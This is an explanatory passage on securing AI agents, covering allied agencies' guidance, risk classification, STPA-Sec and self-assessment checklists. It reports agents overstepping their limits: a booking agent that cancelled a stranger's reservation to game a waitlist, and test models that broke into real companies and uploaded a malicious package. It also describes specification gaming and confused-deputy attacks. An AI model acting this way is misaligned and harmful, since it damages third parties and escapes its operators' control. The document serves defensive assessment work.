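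An agent works in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as "search case files" and "send email". The model replies with a request to use one of them, and the software carries out the request with real permissions and adds the result to the next prompt. The loop repeats until the task is finished. Each result can bring outside text into the prompt, and the model's mistakes can take effect whenever the software carries out a request.

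Small error rates add up over many steps. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and each case takes 20 actions, the chance of at least one harmful action in a case is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

An office that handles 200 cases a day would then have about four such cases daily. This estimate assumes that mistakes are independent, so it does not account for a planted instruction that affects fifty cases at once.

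The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is the joint work of six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, while NCSC-NZ (2026) dates it 1 May. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

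### Privilege risks and the procurement agent

Privilege comes first because an agent's permissions set an upper limit on the damage it can do directly. The agencies' invented example runs as follows:

1. An organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts.
2. It reviews these permissions only once, at launch.
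3. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust them without checking.
4. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everyone considered low-risk.
5. The attacker sends carefully worded requests. The agent carries them out with its own permissions, changing contracts and approving payments.
6. The logs show a trusted agent doing its usual work, so nobody notices for some time.

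The fifth step makes the agent a **confused deputy**, the comparison David C used for prompt injection, because the attacker can use the agent's permissions. Every access check passes because the financial system checks the agent's identity, not the requester's. One remedy is to allow an action only if both the agent and the requester have permission for it. An agent answering a claimant's email at the benefits office could then open only that claimant's file, provided the office has confirmed who sent the email.

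**Scope creep** usually means a system's role or access grows without anyone deciding it should, as in the second and third steps. The agencies also use the term for permissions that were too broad from the start, such as a calendar bot's permission to read everyone's meetings. An assessor can look for both by listing the access the agent's task requires and comparing it with what the agent's account can currently do.

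**Excessive agency** is a wider term from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. The six agencies do not use the phrase, but they refer readers to the OWASP list that contains it. OWASP divides it into three parts, and the procurement agent has all of them. It has tools that can change contracts, although its job is to approve purchases (excessive functionality), it can reach far more records than it needs (excessive permissions), and it can approve a payment without a human (excessive autonomy). Least privilege deals mainly with the first two, so an agent with exactly the right access could still make a costly payment by mistake.

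Much of this attack would also work against an ordinary payments program given the same access just as carelessly. But an attacker would normally have to find a flaw in that program's code, whereas a language model may act on a persuasive message.

### Design, behaviour, structure and accountability

*Design and configuration* risks come from decisions made before or during installation. In the agencies' example, a customer-support agent checks its permissions at start-up and relies on the stored result afterward. An attacker who takes over an outside scheduling component can use that old approval to reach account functions, then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A similar problem could arise at the benefits office if a caseworker changed teams at noon and the agent was still using the caseworker's old permissions to open files at three o'clock. Checking permissions at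 each request would prevent this.

*Behaviour* risks include specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The agencies describe an agent that must maximise a system's uptime and turns off security updates because they require restarts. Their longer example fits this group less well, because it is another case of the confused deputy problem. A malicious employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs. The agent follows its instructions, but it should not accept such an instruction from someone outside the IT team.

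*Structural* risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. One agent may invent a fact when its search fails, and the next may treat it as true. Agents also tend to choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and attackers can publish harmful tools under names that resemble those of legitimate tools.

*Accountability* risks appear afterwards, when an organisation tries to find out what happened. If separate agents plan a payment, look up the details and send the money, each may keep its own log, and the error may not be explained in any of them. An agent can also act differently when given the same prompt twice. This weakens the earlier test for the drafting assistant, in which the office reruns a suspicious prompt without the attachment. With an agent, the office would have to repeat the test many times, on a copy of the system that cannot send real emails.

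### Classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and choosing safeguards to match. They give this one line and no scale. The benefits office might start like this:

| Action | Harm if it is wrong | Likelihood | Can the office undo it? | Safeguard |
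|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge an email | Slight confusion | High | No, but it hardly matters | None needed |
| Change bank details | A claimant misses a month's rent | Medium, since fraudsters want this | Yes, until the next payment run | Wait three days and notify the claimant |
| Remove duplicate attachments | Evidence for a claim disappears | Medium | Yes, if the office keeps copies | Keep deleted files for 90 days |
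| Send a letter that shows a home address | Danger to someone's life | Low | No | A caseworker sends it |

Reversibility is more useful for deciding when to check an action than as a third score to multiply by the other two. Harm that the office can undo already gets a lower harm score, so multiplying would count reversibility twice. The office can check a deleted attachment afterwards, but it needs to check a letter before sending it.

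Reversibility also depends on how soon somebody notices a mistake. The office can correct a false bank account on Thursday, but after Friday's payment run the money may be gone. The three-day wait gives people time to notice, even if the model is no more reliable than before.

### Why component-by-component review can fail

The table considers one action at a time, so it misses harm that comes from combining actions. Suppose the office has adopted the defence suggested earlier, so the program compares a sender's email address with the one on file before it retrieves anything. Suppose the agent can also update a claimant's email address on request. The man who wants to find his former partner can then get past the check with two messages. In the first, he writes in her name from a new account and says that her email address has changed. The next day, he uses the same account to ask for a copy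 of her latest letter. His address now matches the one on file, so the agent sends the letter.

Each part worked as its designers intended. The address check, the update tool and the letter tool could each pass a separate test, and the man did not need to use prompt injection.

The agencies recommend system-theoretic analysis for this reason. They argue that security risks in agent systems often emerge from interactions between models, people, tools and data, and that traditional component-level analysis is therefore insufficient. The method they name is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, together with its security extension, STPA-Sec. It treats a loss as a failure to keep a system under control, whether or not any part has broken. Applied to the benefits office, its steps are:

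1. **Name the losses to prevent.** A claimant's address must not reach someone who may hurt her.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The diagram shows who or what can give commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back. Here it includes the manager, caseworkers, agent, case database and mail server.
3. **Find the unsafe commands.** For each command, participants ask whether harm would follow if it came when it should not, failed to come, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasted too long or too short a time. "Send letter" is unsafe soon after an unconfirmed change of email address.
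4. **Work out how each could happen.** Participants look for causes, including deliberate ones such as the man's two messages.

The resulting rule for the whole system is that the office confirms every change of email address through a contact detail it already held, and sends no letters to the new address until it has done so.

STPA-Sec takes skilled people several days or more. The analysis depends on the quality of the diagram, which may soon be out of date if an agent can add tools or create further agents. The method also produces no probabilities, so the office would still need the risk estimates described in the previous section. It would also still need a component review, which is a better way to find an outdated software library. The agencies include STPA-Sec among their recommendations for a field that is still developing.

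### The gym-booking case

In August 2026 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book a gym class. The agent ran on the OpenClaw platform with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Willison (2026). It got around the booking system's time limit and reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed.

Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for another class, and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the agent's reply that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that "I tested this with the person in waitlist position #1". The test cancelled that customer's place and moved Andrew up to third. The agent could not restore the place.

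Australian organisations described the event differently. AUSCERT (2026), an incident response team, said it was believed to be Australia's first known autonomous AI-powered cyber attack. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) treated it as goal misalignment and specification gaming, and wrote that the user had not explicitly approved the action.

The other customer's reservation changed without permission, which is a loss of integrity, and the missing check was a vulnerability. As far as anyone has reported, nobody meant to harm the gym or the other customer, but the gym has to make the same repair as it would after a deliberate attack. The gym did not choose to use an agent, so an assessment of an ordinary website now has to allow for its customers' agents.

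### Models that entered real systems during tests

The gym agent had an everyday task, whereas Anthropic's incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the company had told its models to break into something. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's computers. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

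Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes what followed:

- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and other credentials, and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
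- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was mainly at fault and the models had reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones.

In September Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. It now found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed what it saw. Making it clearer that the environment was real hardly affected its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when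 the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic still considered the configuration error the immediate cause, but the error had exposed a second failure in the models themselves. The company was investigating its own products, and has given the evaluation organisation METR access for an independent inquiry.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This incident is harder to blame on configuration because the institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

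### Does unintended behaviour belong in a cybersecurity assessment?

One view is that the security team's job is to contain a system, whatever it does, and that the reasons for a model's behaviour are a matter for its developer. Cybersecurity deals with adversaries, and the NIST taxonomy leaves out failures that involve none. McKerchar takes roughly this position for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. He calls OpenAI's similar incident, in which test models reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, more of a containment story than an attacker story, and argues that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. Anthropic provides some support, since it believes that properly sealed test environments would have prevented its four incidents.

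Scope is also a practical worry. If every unwanted output counted as a security problem, an assessment would have to cover Zillow's house price estimates as well as stolen passwords, and the assessors may know nothing about house prices.

An assessor cannot design good containment without considering what the system may do. Anthropic admits that a test range may appear low-risk because everything inside it is fictional. An assessor who reasons this way considers what an intruder could take but overlooks what the model could do to others if the range had an opening. Sealing the system off is also impossible for many useful agents, such as a booking agent that has to reach booking websites.

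The six agencies agree with the second answer, since their guidance includes risks from agents' behaviour, and they have the better case. But the worry about limits is reasonable, and a workable rule is to include unintended behaviour when it could damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anyone's systems or data. This rule covers the gym cancellation and the agent that switches off security updates, but not a poor price forecast. Assessors can leave the question of why a model behaved as it did to the developer, who has the means to investigate it.

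Estimating the likelihood needs a different method, because there is no attacker whose costs and profits the office could model. The incidents suggest one. In at least two of Anthropic's cases, the trouble began when a model could not reach its intended target, and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the gym class as sold out. An office could therefore estimate:

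incidents a year = tasks × share blocked × share where the agent tries a forbidden route × share where that route is open

An agent that handles 20,000 tasks a year and is blocked on 2% of them would face 400 blocked tasks. If it tried a forbidden route in 1% of those and found the route open a quarter of the time, it would cause one incident a year. These figures are invented, but the office can measure how many tasks are blocked. It can also reduce the risk by giving the agent an easy way to hand a blocked task to a caseworker, and by closing routes that should not be open.

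Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to attack anything. But in the gym case, an older Claude model cancelled a stranger's place after a fairly ordinary request, which is a reason for caution about this view.

### Low-risk tasks only?

The six agencies write in their introduction that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work, so some organisations have evidently gone beyond this advice already.

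Other passages are less strict. The agencies conclude that organisations should deploy agents gradually, "beginning with" clearly defined low-risk tasks. After the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, starting with lower-risk uses and then expanding agents' autonomy and privileges. It also expects agents to greatly help cyber defenders. An agent that investigates break-ins or repairs servers needs access to sensitive systems, so permanently limiting agents to low-risk tasks would rule out much of that work.

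Recognising a low-risk task is harder. Booking a gym class looks like an obvious one. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* notes that marketing for AI agents nearly always uses bookings as the main example, and asks what Andrew could have done more responsibly. Businesses use agents for similar work. Sugue (2026), in *AGIG wins award for AI booking service for meter changes*, reports that an Australian gas network operator replaced a paper and telephone process with an agent that books, moves and cancels appointments. This single deployment does not show how widely organisations use agents, but many managers would regard such a task as safe.

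Whether a task is safe to give an agent depends on what else the agent can reach. A mistake by a booking agent that can cancel only the signed-in customer's appointment inconveniences one person, but if the agent can cancel anyone's appointment, a single error could empty the week's schedule. The advice makes more sense if an organisation rates each task by the worst action the agent's access allows, including harm to outsiders. Under this rule, the benefits office could let an agent arrange appointments, but not through the service account that can read every case file.

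The agencies' advice is a sound starting point, but it is too vague to follow as a lasting rule. Organisations that already use agents for sensitive work need to know which permissions to remove first.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore signed the French-led risk analysis but did not join the six-agency guidance. Its Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published general guidelines on securing AI systems in 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures, and then wrote an addendum on agents for public consultation. Computer Weekly dates the addendum to October 2025, about six months before the six-agency guidance, while the page for the CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is dated 17 June 2026.

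The addendum is for system owners, who already have the 2024 documents. The six agencies address developers, vendors and operators in one document, so a small office has to pick out the parts that apply to it, but that document puts the five scenarios and the discussion of specification gaming in one place.

*Securing Agentic AI*, a discussion paper by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) and the research organisation FAR.AI, describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents. The six agencies take a similar position. They want organisations to manage agents within existing security frameworks, which sounds more confident, but they also call for new evaluation methods and warn that rules designed for human staff do not always suit agents.

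Singapore divides guidance on agents between two authorities. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates the digital sector, has a separate governance framework for agents. It calls the framework a "living document", has asked companies for case studies, and is preparing guidelines for testing agents. An event like the gym cancellation could concern both authorities, so an organisation that follows only the security documents should check whether the governance framework also covers its agent.

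## Self-assessment questionnaires and checklists

Several agencies have condensed their advice into lists that organisations can work through themselves. One of the shortest is a three-page appendix to the joint risk analysis by ANSSI and its partners, which contains 13 questions and a checklist of more than forty actions. A small office could answer the questions in an afternoon, but how much it learns depends on the kind of list it uses and who fills it in.

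### Questions, checklists, maturity models and audits

People use "assessment" to mean at least four different things. The table applies each meaning to one weakness at the benefits office: the service account can read every case file.

| Instrument | What it might contain | What the office has at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A question that prompts thought | "Who can read the case files, and why?" | A discussion, and perhaps some new worries |
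| A checklist of actions | "Limit each account to the files its task needs" | A record of what staff believe they have done |
| A scored maturity model | "How well do you control access, from 1 to 5?" | A score or stage |
| An audit | An auditor signs in with the account and tries to open an unrelated file | A finding against a stated requirement, with evidence |

The US defence department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) states that the questions in its risk guide are meant to make people think about risk and are not "go/no-go criteria". A project team that treated a completed copy as permission to launch would be misusing the guide.

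SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026) is a maturity model with 15 questions. It takes about ten minutes and places an organisation at one of five stages, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". A single score can hide a serious weakness, though. If the benefits office scored 4 on each of four topics and 1 on access control, its average would look respectable at 3.4, even though one stolen password would expose every claimant. The office should therefore start with the breakdown of the score, which SANS Institute also provides.

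An audit needs a stated requirement and an auditor who is not checking their own work. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) lists interview questions for assessors to ask about AI security controls. Some of these questions could also appear in a self-assessment, but an assessor who doubts an answer can ask to see the settings.

### The thirteen questions, answered for the benefits office

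The questions from ANSSI and its partners cover purpose and law, access, suppliers, cloud services and the ability to leave them, business impact, security at each stage of the life cycle, and protection of the model and data. ANSSI and its partners supply no scores, pass mark or model answers. The office answers the questions below for the assistant that only drafts replies. The questions are shortened.

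| Subject | Question | The office's answer | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and law | Have we documented a legitimate purpose? | Yes, drafting replies to claimants | Needs evidence: a document that also rules out deciding claims |
| | Does the system comply with the law? | The contractor says so | Needs evidence: the office's own legal check |
| Access | Who has access in each phase? | Caseworkers and the contractor; nobody is sure about the model company's staff | No yes or no: the office has to write a list |
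| | Do we apply least privilege? | No, the service account can read every file | Reveals a risk |
| Suppliers | What does the system depend on? | The contractor, the model company, its data centre and some unknown software packages | No yes or no: the list has a gap |
| | What are our suppliers' reputation and financial health? | The model company is large; the contractor has four employees | No yes or no: a matter of judgement |
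| | Do they meet security standards? | Both say yes | Needs evidence: current certificates that cover this service |
| Cloud and exit | Do we need a cloud service, and have we assessed the consequences? | Yes to the first half, no to the second | Reveals a risk |
| | Could we leave the supplier, by contract and in practice? | The contract gives one month's notice; a replacement would take six | Reveals a risk |
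| Business impact | How does AI affect our work, and could a malfunction endanger the organisation? | The office would cope, but a claimant might not | No yes or no |
| Life cycle | Do we have a security foundation at each stage? | Yes, except for retirement | Reveals a risk |
| Model and data | Should our models stay confidential? | We have no copy of the parameters | Mostly for the model company, but the office must protect its API key |
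| | Do we protect personal data suitably? | Yes, few people can open the log | Needs evidence: proof that log entries disappear after twelve months |

Least privilege is the easiest checklist item to get wrong. A contractor might honestly answer "yes" because the AI assistant's service account can read files but cannot change them. The person who wrote the program was thinking about damage to the database, but a woman hiding from her former partner needs protection from someone reading it. A better question would ask which files the account can open and which of those the assistant needs for a single email.

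In the business impact question, ANSSI and its partners ask whether a malfunction could endanger "my organisation". A leaked address would not endanger the benefits office, so an office that read the question literally could answer "no" and move on without recording a danger to someone's life. Anyone who uses the question should also ask about danger to the people whose data the system handles.

The second cloud question is about reversibility, the ability to take data and work back from a provider. ANSSI and its partners ask about the contract clause and whether the move is technically feasible in the time available. Moving two terabytes of documents over a connection of 100 megabits a second would take about 44 hours, which is manageable. The benefits office already keeps its case files in its own database, but replacing the model would be harder. It would have to choose another model,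 adapt the system prompt and repeat its tests, which would take six months, and it has only one month's notice. Caseworkers would write every reply themselves until the replacement was ready.

Questions that begin with "who" or "what" are harder to dismiss than those that invite a "yes". For example, CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks which official is responsible for authorising the system. An organisation can answer only with a name, so the gap is obvious if it has none.

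None of the 13 questions mentions prompt injection, so the office could answer them all carefully and still overlook the man who emails the shared mailbox in his former partner's name. It would have to identify that threat through an attack scenario, as described earlier.

### The eight groups of actions

The checklist that follows the questions is more technical. ANSSI and its partners divide it into eight groups, each with between three and eleven main actions:

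- **General recommendations**, such as carrying out a dedicated risk analysis that considers the whole organisation
- **Infrastructure and architecture**, such as controlling access to critical AI components
- **Deployment plan**, such as making sure that security does not get worse as the system grows
- **Resources used**, such as checking that nobody has altered a model file before loading it
- **The learning process**, such as securing access to training data
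- **Reliability of the application**, such as requiring multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity besides the password, for all administration
- **Organisational strategy**, such as preparing a way to work without the AI system
- **Preventive measures**, such as regular staff training and security audits

One action here addresses prompt injection by calling for filters to detect malicious instructions. Filters are weak protection on their own because attackers can keep rephrasing an instruction. The office would get more protection from the least privilege question.

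Some actions are much easier to verify than others. The office can check multi-factor authentication in a few minutes by trying to sign in without the second factor. It is hard to see how it could check whether staff have "thoughtfully and appropriately" integrated AI into critical processes. Other actions, such as supervising the system's operation, are ongoing, so a tick shows only that somebody was doing them on the day the checklist was filled in.

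The benefits office can also skip most of the learning-process group, because it doesn't train a model and those actions are the model company's responsibility. It should mark them "not ours" and name the company that has to answer, because a blank box could mean either that the action does not apply or that nobody checked.

Neither list includes an incident response plan, although the main text of the joint analysis mentions incident management among existing good practices. ANSSI and its partners describe the appendix as a high-level overview, not an exhaustive list, so the omission is not exactly an error. However, an office that used only the appendix would have no plan to follow if an address leaked.

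### How other instruments compare

The joint analysis came after several longer questionnaires. In July 2020 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which covered seven subjects, including fairness and human oversight. Its security questions were more specific about attacks than the 13 questions in the joint analysis. They covered data poisoning, model evasion and model inversion, as well as whether the developers had tried to attack their own system and how long they would supply security updates. The expert group wanted the team answering the questions to include engineers, lawyers and managers. The list did not mention prompt injection, and was published more than two years before the public release of ChatGPT.

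Singapore's 2024 companion guide contains measures that system owners "may consider", according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *CSA publishes addendum to guidelines and companion guide on securing AI systems* (2026). Owners decide which measures to use, and the guide's detailed case studies include how to carry out a risk assessment. AI Verify, Singapore's separate testing framework, requires more from the person who answers. Each item consists of an outcome, the steps needed to reach it, and the documents or measurements that would prove the steps took place. Security is one of the framework's 11 principles.

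*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, advisory guidelines from Ireland's NCSC-IE, contains more than seventy questions for public bodies, grouped under seven principles. NCSC-IE wrote the guidelines for organisations that may have no AI security specialist. Six questions cover incident response, including whether the organisation keeps enough records to reconstruct what happened. Most are yes/no questions, but many require judgement, such as whether monitoring is "adequate".

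NCSC-IE also work through two examples, both stricter about case files than the benefits office is. In one, a department of about 500 staff allows a browser-based assistant but forbids them to submit case files or personal data. In the other, a large department builds a chatbot about entitlements, with an internal version for caseworkers, and excludes live case files and personal data from the material that either version draws on. The benefits office puts a case file into every prompt. Its design may still be justified, since an assistant without the file could write only general replies, but the office should be able to explain why it needs the whole file when a larger department decided to manage without any.

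NCSC-IE have announced an Excel project tool to go with the guidelines, in which a team records evidence for each control, along with decisions, risks and the people responsible. They also plan to publish a full mapping from the seven principles to CyFun, the general security framework they recommend. A team could then reuse evidence it has already collected for CyFun.

Malaysia's National Cyber Security Agency (NACSA) published a framework in 2026 for securing AI systems from development to retirement, in both the public and private sectors. Before its publication, Skrine's *AI Security Guidelines Expected in July 2026* reported that the framework would be a reference, not a requirement, for the time being. In The Star's *Risk-based approach vital in ensuring digital safety* (2026), NACSA's chief executive, Megat Zuhairy Megat Tajuddin, said the agency expects each AI agent to have its own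 traceable identity, a named owner, minimum permissions that expire, continuous monitoring and a "kill switch". It also expects a person to approve high-impact actions such as password resets and changes to payment recipients. The benefits office could turn each of these expectations into a question about the agent it was considering. Requiring human approval would stop that agent from changing a claimant's bank details by itself.

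*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, provides an interactive tool for developers, security experts and policy professionals. The user answers questions about a system, and the tool returns a tailored list of security controls. Hodgson and colleagues do not intend it to replace legal advice, compliance frameworks or expert consultation.

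RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of the same guide, explains how its writers put the controls in order. They took threats from two published lists and calculated a weighted sum for each control. In its simplest form this is

score of a control = sum of the weights of the threats it mitigates

For example, RAND's *Operate* lists five threats that an organisation can reduce by letting only authorised users reach the model's interface. If every threat had a weight of 1, this control would score 5. A control that worked only against prompt injection would score 3 even if prompt injection had three times the weight of any other threat. Broad controls therefore tend to come first, which is sensible for an organisation that has done nothing yet. The benefits office might need the narrower control more, because it already limits who can use the assistant and its most worrying attacker gets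 in by sending an email. RAND calls its order a starting point for this sort of reason.

Google has a similar tool. BetaNews' *Google launches new AI risk assessment tool* describes an instant report that lists the risks to a user's system, the reason for each and possible remedies. The quality of the report is limited by the accuracy of the user's answers. One of the questions in Google's *Risk Self Assessment* is whether the organisation has "a complete inventory" of its models, datasets and related code. Staff who know of no missing items will probably answer "yes", even if they have never looked for any.

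### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment costs much less than an outside audit. If two people at the benefits office spend a day on it, the office pays a few hundred euros in wages, while an audit could easily cost more than the office spends on the assistant in a year. An agency can also publish one questionnaire for thousands of organisations, whereas each audit takes a qualified person days or weeks. Without self-assessment, many small organisations would realistically have no assessment at all.

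The staff also know things that an outsider would have to discover. A caseworker knows that some claimants are hiding from relatives, that old case numbers appear on letters, and that Monday's queue is so long that people skim the drafts. An auditor with a standard checklist and two days on site might miss all three, even while finding the outdated software library.

A self-assessment takes little effort to repeat. The model's provider can replace it at any time, and the office could then go through the relevant questions again the same week, long before an auditor's next visit.

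### Incentives, skills and box-ticking

People who complete self-assessments often have a reason to answer favourably. At the benefits office, the contractor knows the most about the assistant but also wants to keep the contract. The same problem exists across the industry. RAND says competitive pressures raise questions about whether self-regulation by American AI developers is adequate, though it also warns that overly strict rules could hold back innovation.

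Suppose 100 offices are asked whether they limit their accounts properly. Sixty do, and all of them answer "yes". Of the other 40, half admit the problem and half answer "yes" out of optimism or ignorance. A quarter of the 80 "yes" answers are therefore wrong, while all 20 "no" answers are right. A manager reading a completed questionnaire should spend the available time checking the "yes" answers, since the "no" answers are generally reliable.

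Asking for evidence reduces the problem. The SANS Institute tells users to claim no more than the second of the five stages if they cannot point to a document, policy or metric. This is a useful rule, though an organisation can have an excellent policy that nobody follows. For the service account, a test is better evidence than a document. Someone other than the contractor should try to open a file that the assistant has no reason to read.

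People who lack the relevant skills can give wrong answers without meaning to deceive. An office manager asked whether the system resists model inversion may not know the term, and may answer "yes" because the assistant runs smoothly. Every questionnaire should accept "we don't know" as an answer and treat it as a task to assign. Finding the right person for that task can also take work. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) write in *Operationalizing AI Guidance* that organisations still struggle to put AI to use and that helpful research can get lost among many other efforts. They try to turn high-level goals into practical steps.

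Experienced security staff complain about box-ticking, as do beginners. Dimitri van Zantvliet, director of cybersecurity at Dutch Railways, praises OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* for an approach that deals with real threats "without burdening engineers with irrelevant checklists". The endorsement appears on the project's own page, but the concern is reasonable. An engineer who has to mark thirty items "not applicable" may well mark the next one the same way without reading it. Tools that choose questions or controls to suit the system should help, provided the first few answers are correct, because everything else depends on them.

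The lack of a threshold is harder to fix. The benefits office has found several risks but cannot tell from the joint analysis whether to switch the assistant off. The agencies have a good reason for leaving out a universal pass mark, since it would not suit the newsletter tool and the benefits assistant equally well. The office can still set its own limits. For example, the manager could decide that the assistant will not run while its account can open files unrelated to the email it is answering. The office should set these limits before answering the questions, when nobody yet knows which answers will be inconvenient. NCSC-IE similarly recommends writing down readiness criteria before testing begins.

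### Do the answers match reality?

Evidence from ordinary IT security suggests that self-assessments are somewhat informative, but that outsiders often find problems the organisation did not report. In 2019 the US Defense Department's inspector general audited contractors that held sensitive military information. Their contracts required a set of security controls, and the department had largely taken their word that the controls were in place. The auditors found that contractors had not implemented the controls consistently, and that some had failed to require basic measures such as multi-factor authentication or strong passwords. The department later created a scheme in which outside assessors check some contractors and others continue to assess themselves.

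*Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared organisations' answers to a security questionnaire with insurance claims to see whether the answers predicted incidents. Organisations that reported systematically removing unnecessary functions and insecure settings from their computers were more than five times less likely to have had an incident. Multi-factor authentication made a much smaller difference, and only when organisations used it for all important access. Asking only whether an organisation uses multi-factor authentication would therefore reveal little about its risk.

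The comparison does not prove that these measures prevented the incidents, because organisations that take one precaution usually take others. Insurance customers also have an unusual reason to answer accurately, since they can lose their cover over a false answer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an American manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack. It alleged that the company had claimed to use multi-factor authentication widely but had used it only to protect its firewall, and the company agreed to the cancellation. The benefits office would face no such penalty for a wrong answer to a voluntary questionnaire.

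Both the audit and the insurance study covered familiar controls that people know how to check. Answers about a model's resistance to planted instructions are probably less reliable, because answering "yes" with confidence would require repeated tests, and the supplier may change the model afterwards. Most of the AI questionnaires are also too new for anyone to compare the answers with incidents over several years.

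Malaysia requires operators of critical infrastructure to assess their own cyber risks at least once a year and carry out an audit at least every two years, according to BDO's *Cyber Assurance Advisory*. NACSA lists the 2024 regulations that govern these periods. The rules apply to cybersecurity in general. A similar arrangement would suit AI systems that handle sensitive data, because an auditor could start with the answers from last year's self-assessment and test the most important ones.

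### What Irish public bodies asked for

NCSC-IE's survey is a kind of self-assessment. Twelve of the 77 people invited replied, from eight government departments and four agencies. Nine of the twelve said, in answers that nobody checked, that their organisations had policies and some basic security controls for AI.

Eleven respondents were concerned about shadow AI, seven of them very concerned. Seven respondents named data quality as a difficulty in using AI securely, seven named data protection, and six lacked access to staff with the right skills.

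Twelve answers can establish very little about everyone else. The share of all 77 people concerned about shadow AI could be anywhere from 14% (11 people), if none of the 65 who did not reply were concerned, to 99% (76 people), if all of them were. Treating the twelve as a random sample from a large population gives a narrower 95% range, from about 62% to almost 100%, but people who answer a survey on AI security are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it. The same random-sample calculation gives a range of 21% to 79% for the share lacking skilled staff, which six of the twelve reported.

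The survey is more useful as a list of what organisations worry about. NCSC-IE also held interviews, which could show why people worry but not how many do. When NCSC-IE asked what support would help, the suggestions included advice on buying AI, a list of approved tools and a checklist of "must have" security controls, but it did not publish how many people wanted each.

NCSC-IE describe their assessment and guidelines as a direct response to these needs. The guidelines do not specify which of their seventy-odd questions an organisation must be able to answer "yes" to, and NCSC-IE warn against treating the worked examples as checklists to reproduce. A small public body with money for only five controls would have to choose them itself. NCSC-IE refer organisations to the ETSI standard for detailed provisions.

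## Baseline requirements and security testing

The Irish public bodies that asked for a list of "must have" controls wanted baseline requirements, which are security measures that every system in scope should have, whatever its risk. Europe has had a standard of this kind for AI since December 2025. Most of its text began as voluntary British advice and became part of the standard with relatively few changes to the wording.

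### From advice to a European Standard

The joint guidelines of November 2023 contain recommendations for developers, which NCSC called "suggested behaviours". Twenty-three organisations co-sealed the guidelines (CISA, 2023), but they give companies nothing definite to pass or fail.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) then drafted a code with numbered provisions and consulted on it between May and August 2024. NCSC's *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard* reports 123 responses, with 80% in favour of the approach, 11% against and 9% undecided. Respondents mainly wanted more help implementing the code, so DSIT commissioned an implementation guide. The revised code also gained a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models.

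DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. It defines "shall" as a requirement "for the voluntary Code". Organisations can choose whether to follow the Code, but those that claim to follow it must meet every "shall" provision.

DSIT submitted the text to ETSI, which published it in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To turn a specification into a European Standard, ETSI has to consult and ballot national standards organisations, such as the British Standards Institution. Hall explains this procedure in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*. The procedure ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025 and produced EN 304 223.

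The British Code's provisions passed through review by ETSI's experts and the national ballots almost word for word. The standard also kept at least one apparent mistake from the Code, the definition of affected entities as people "not directly affected" by AI systems. The British government has promised to update its Code to match the standard, which should not take long because so little changed.

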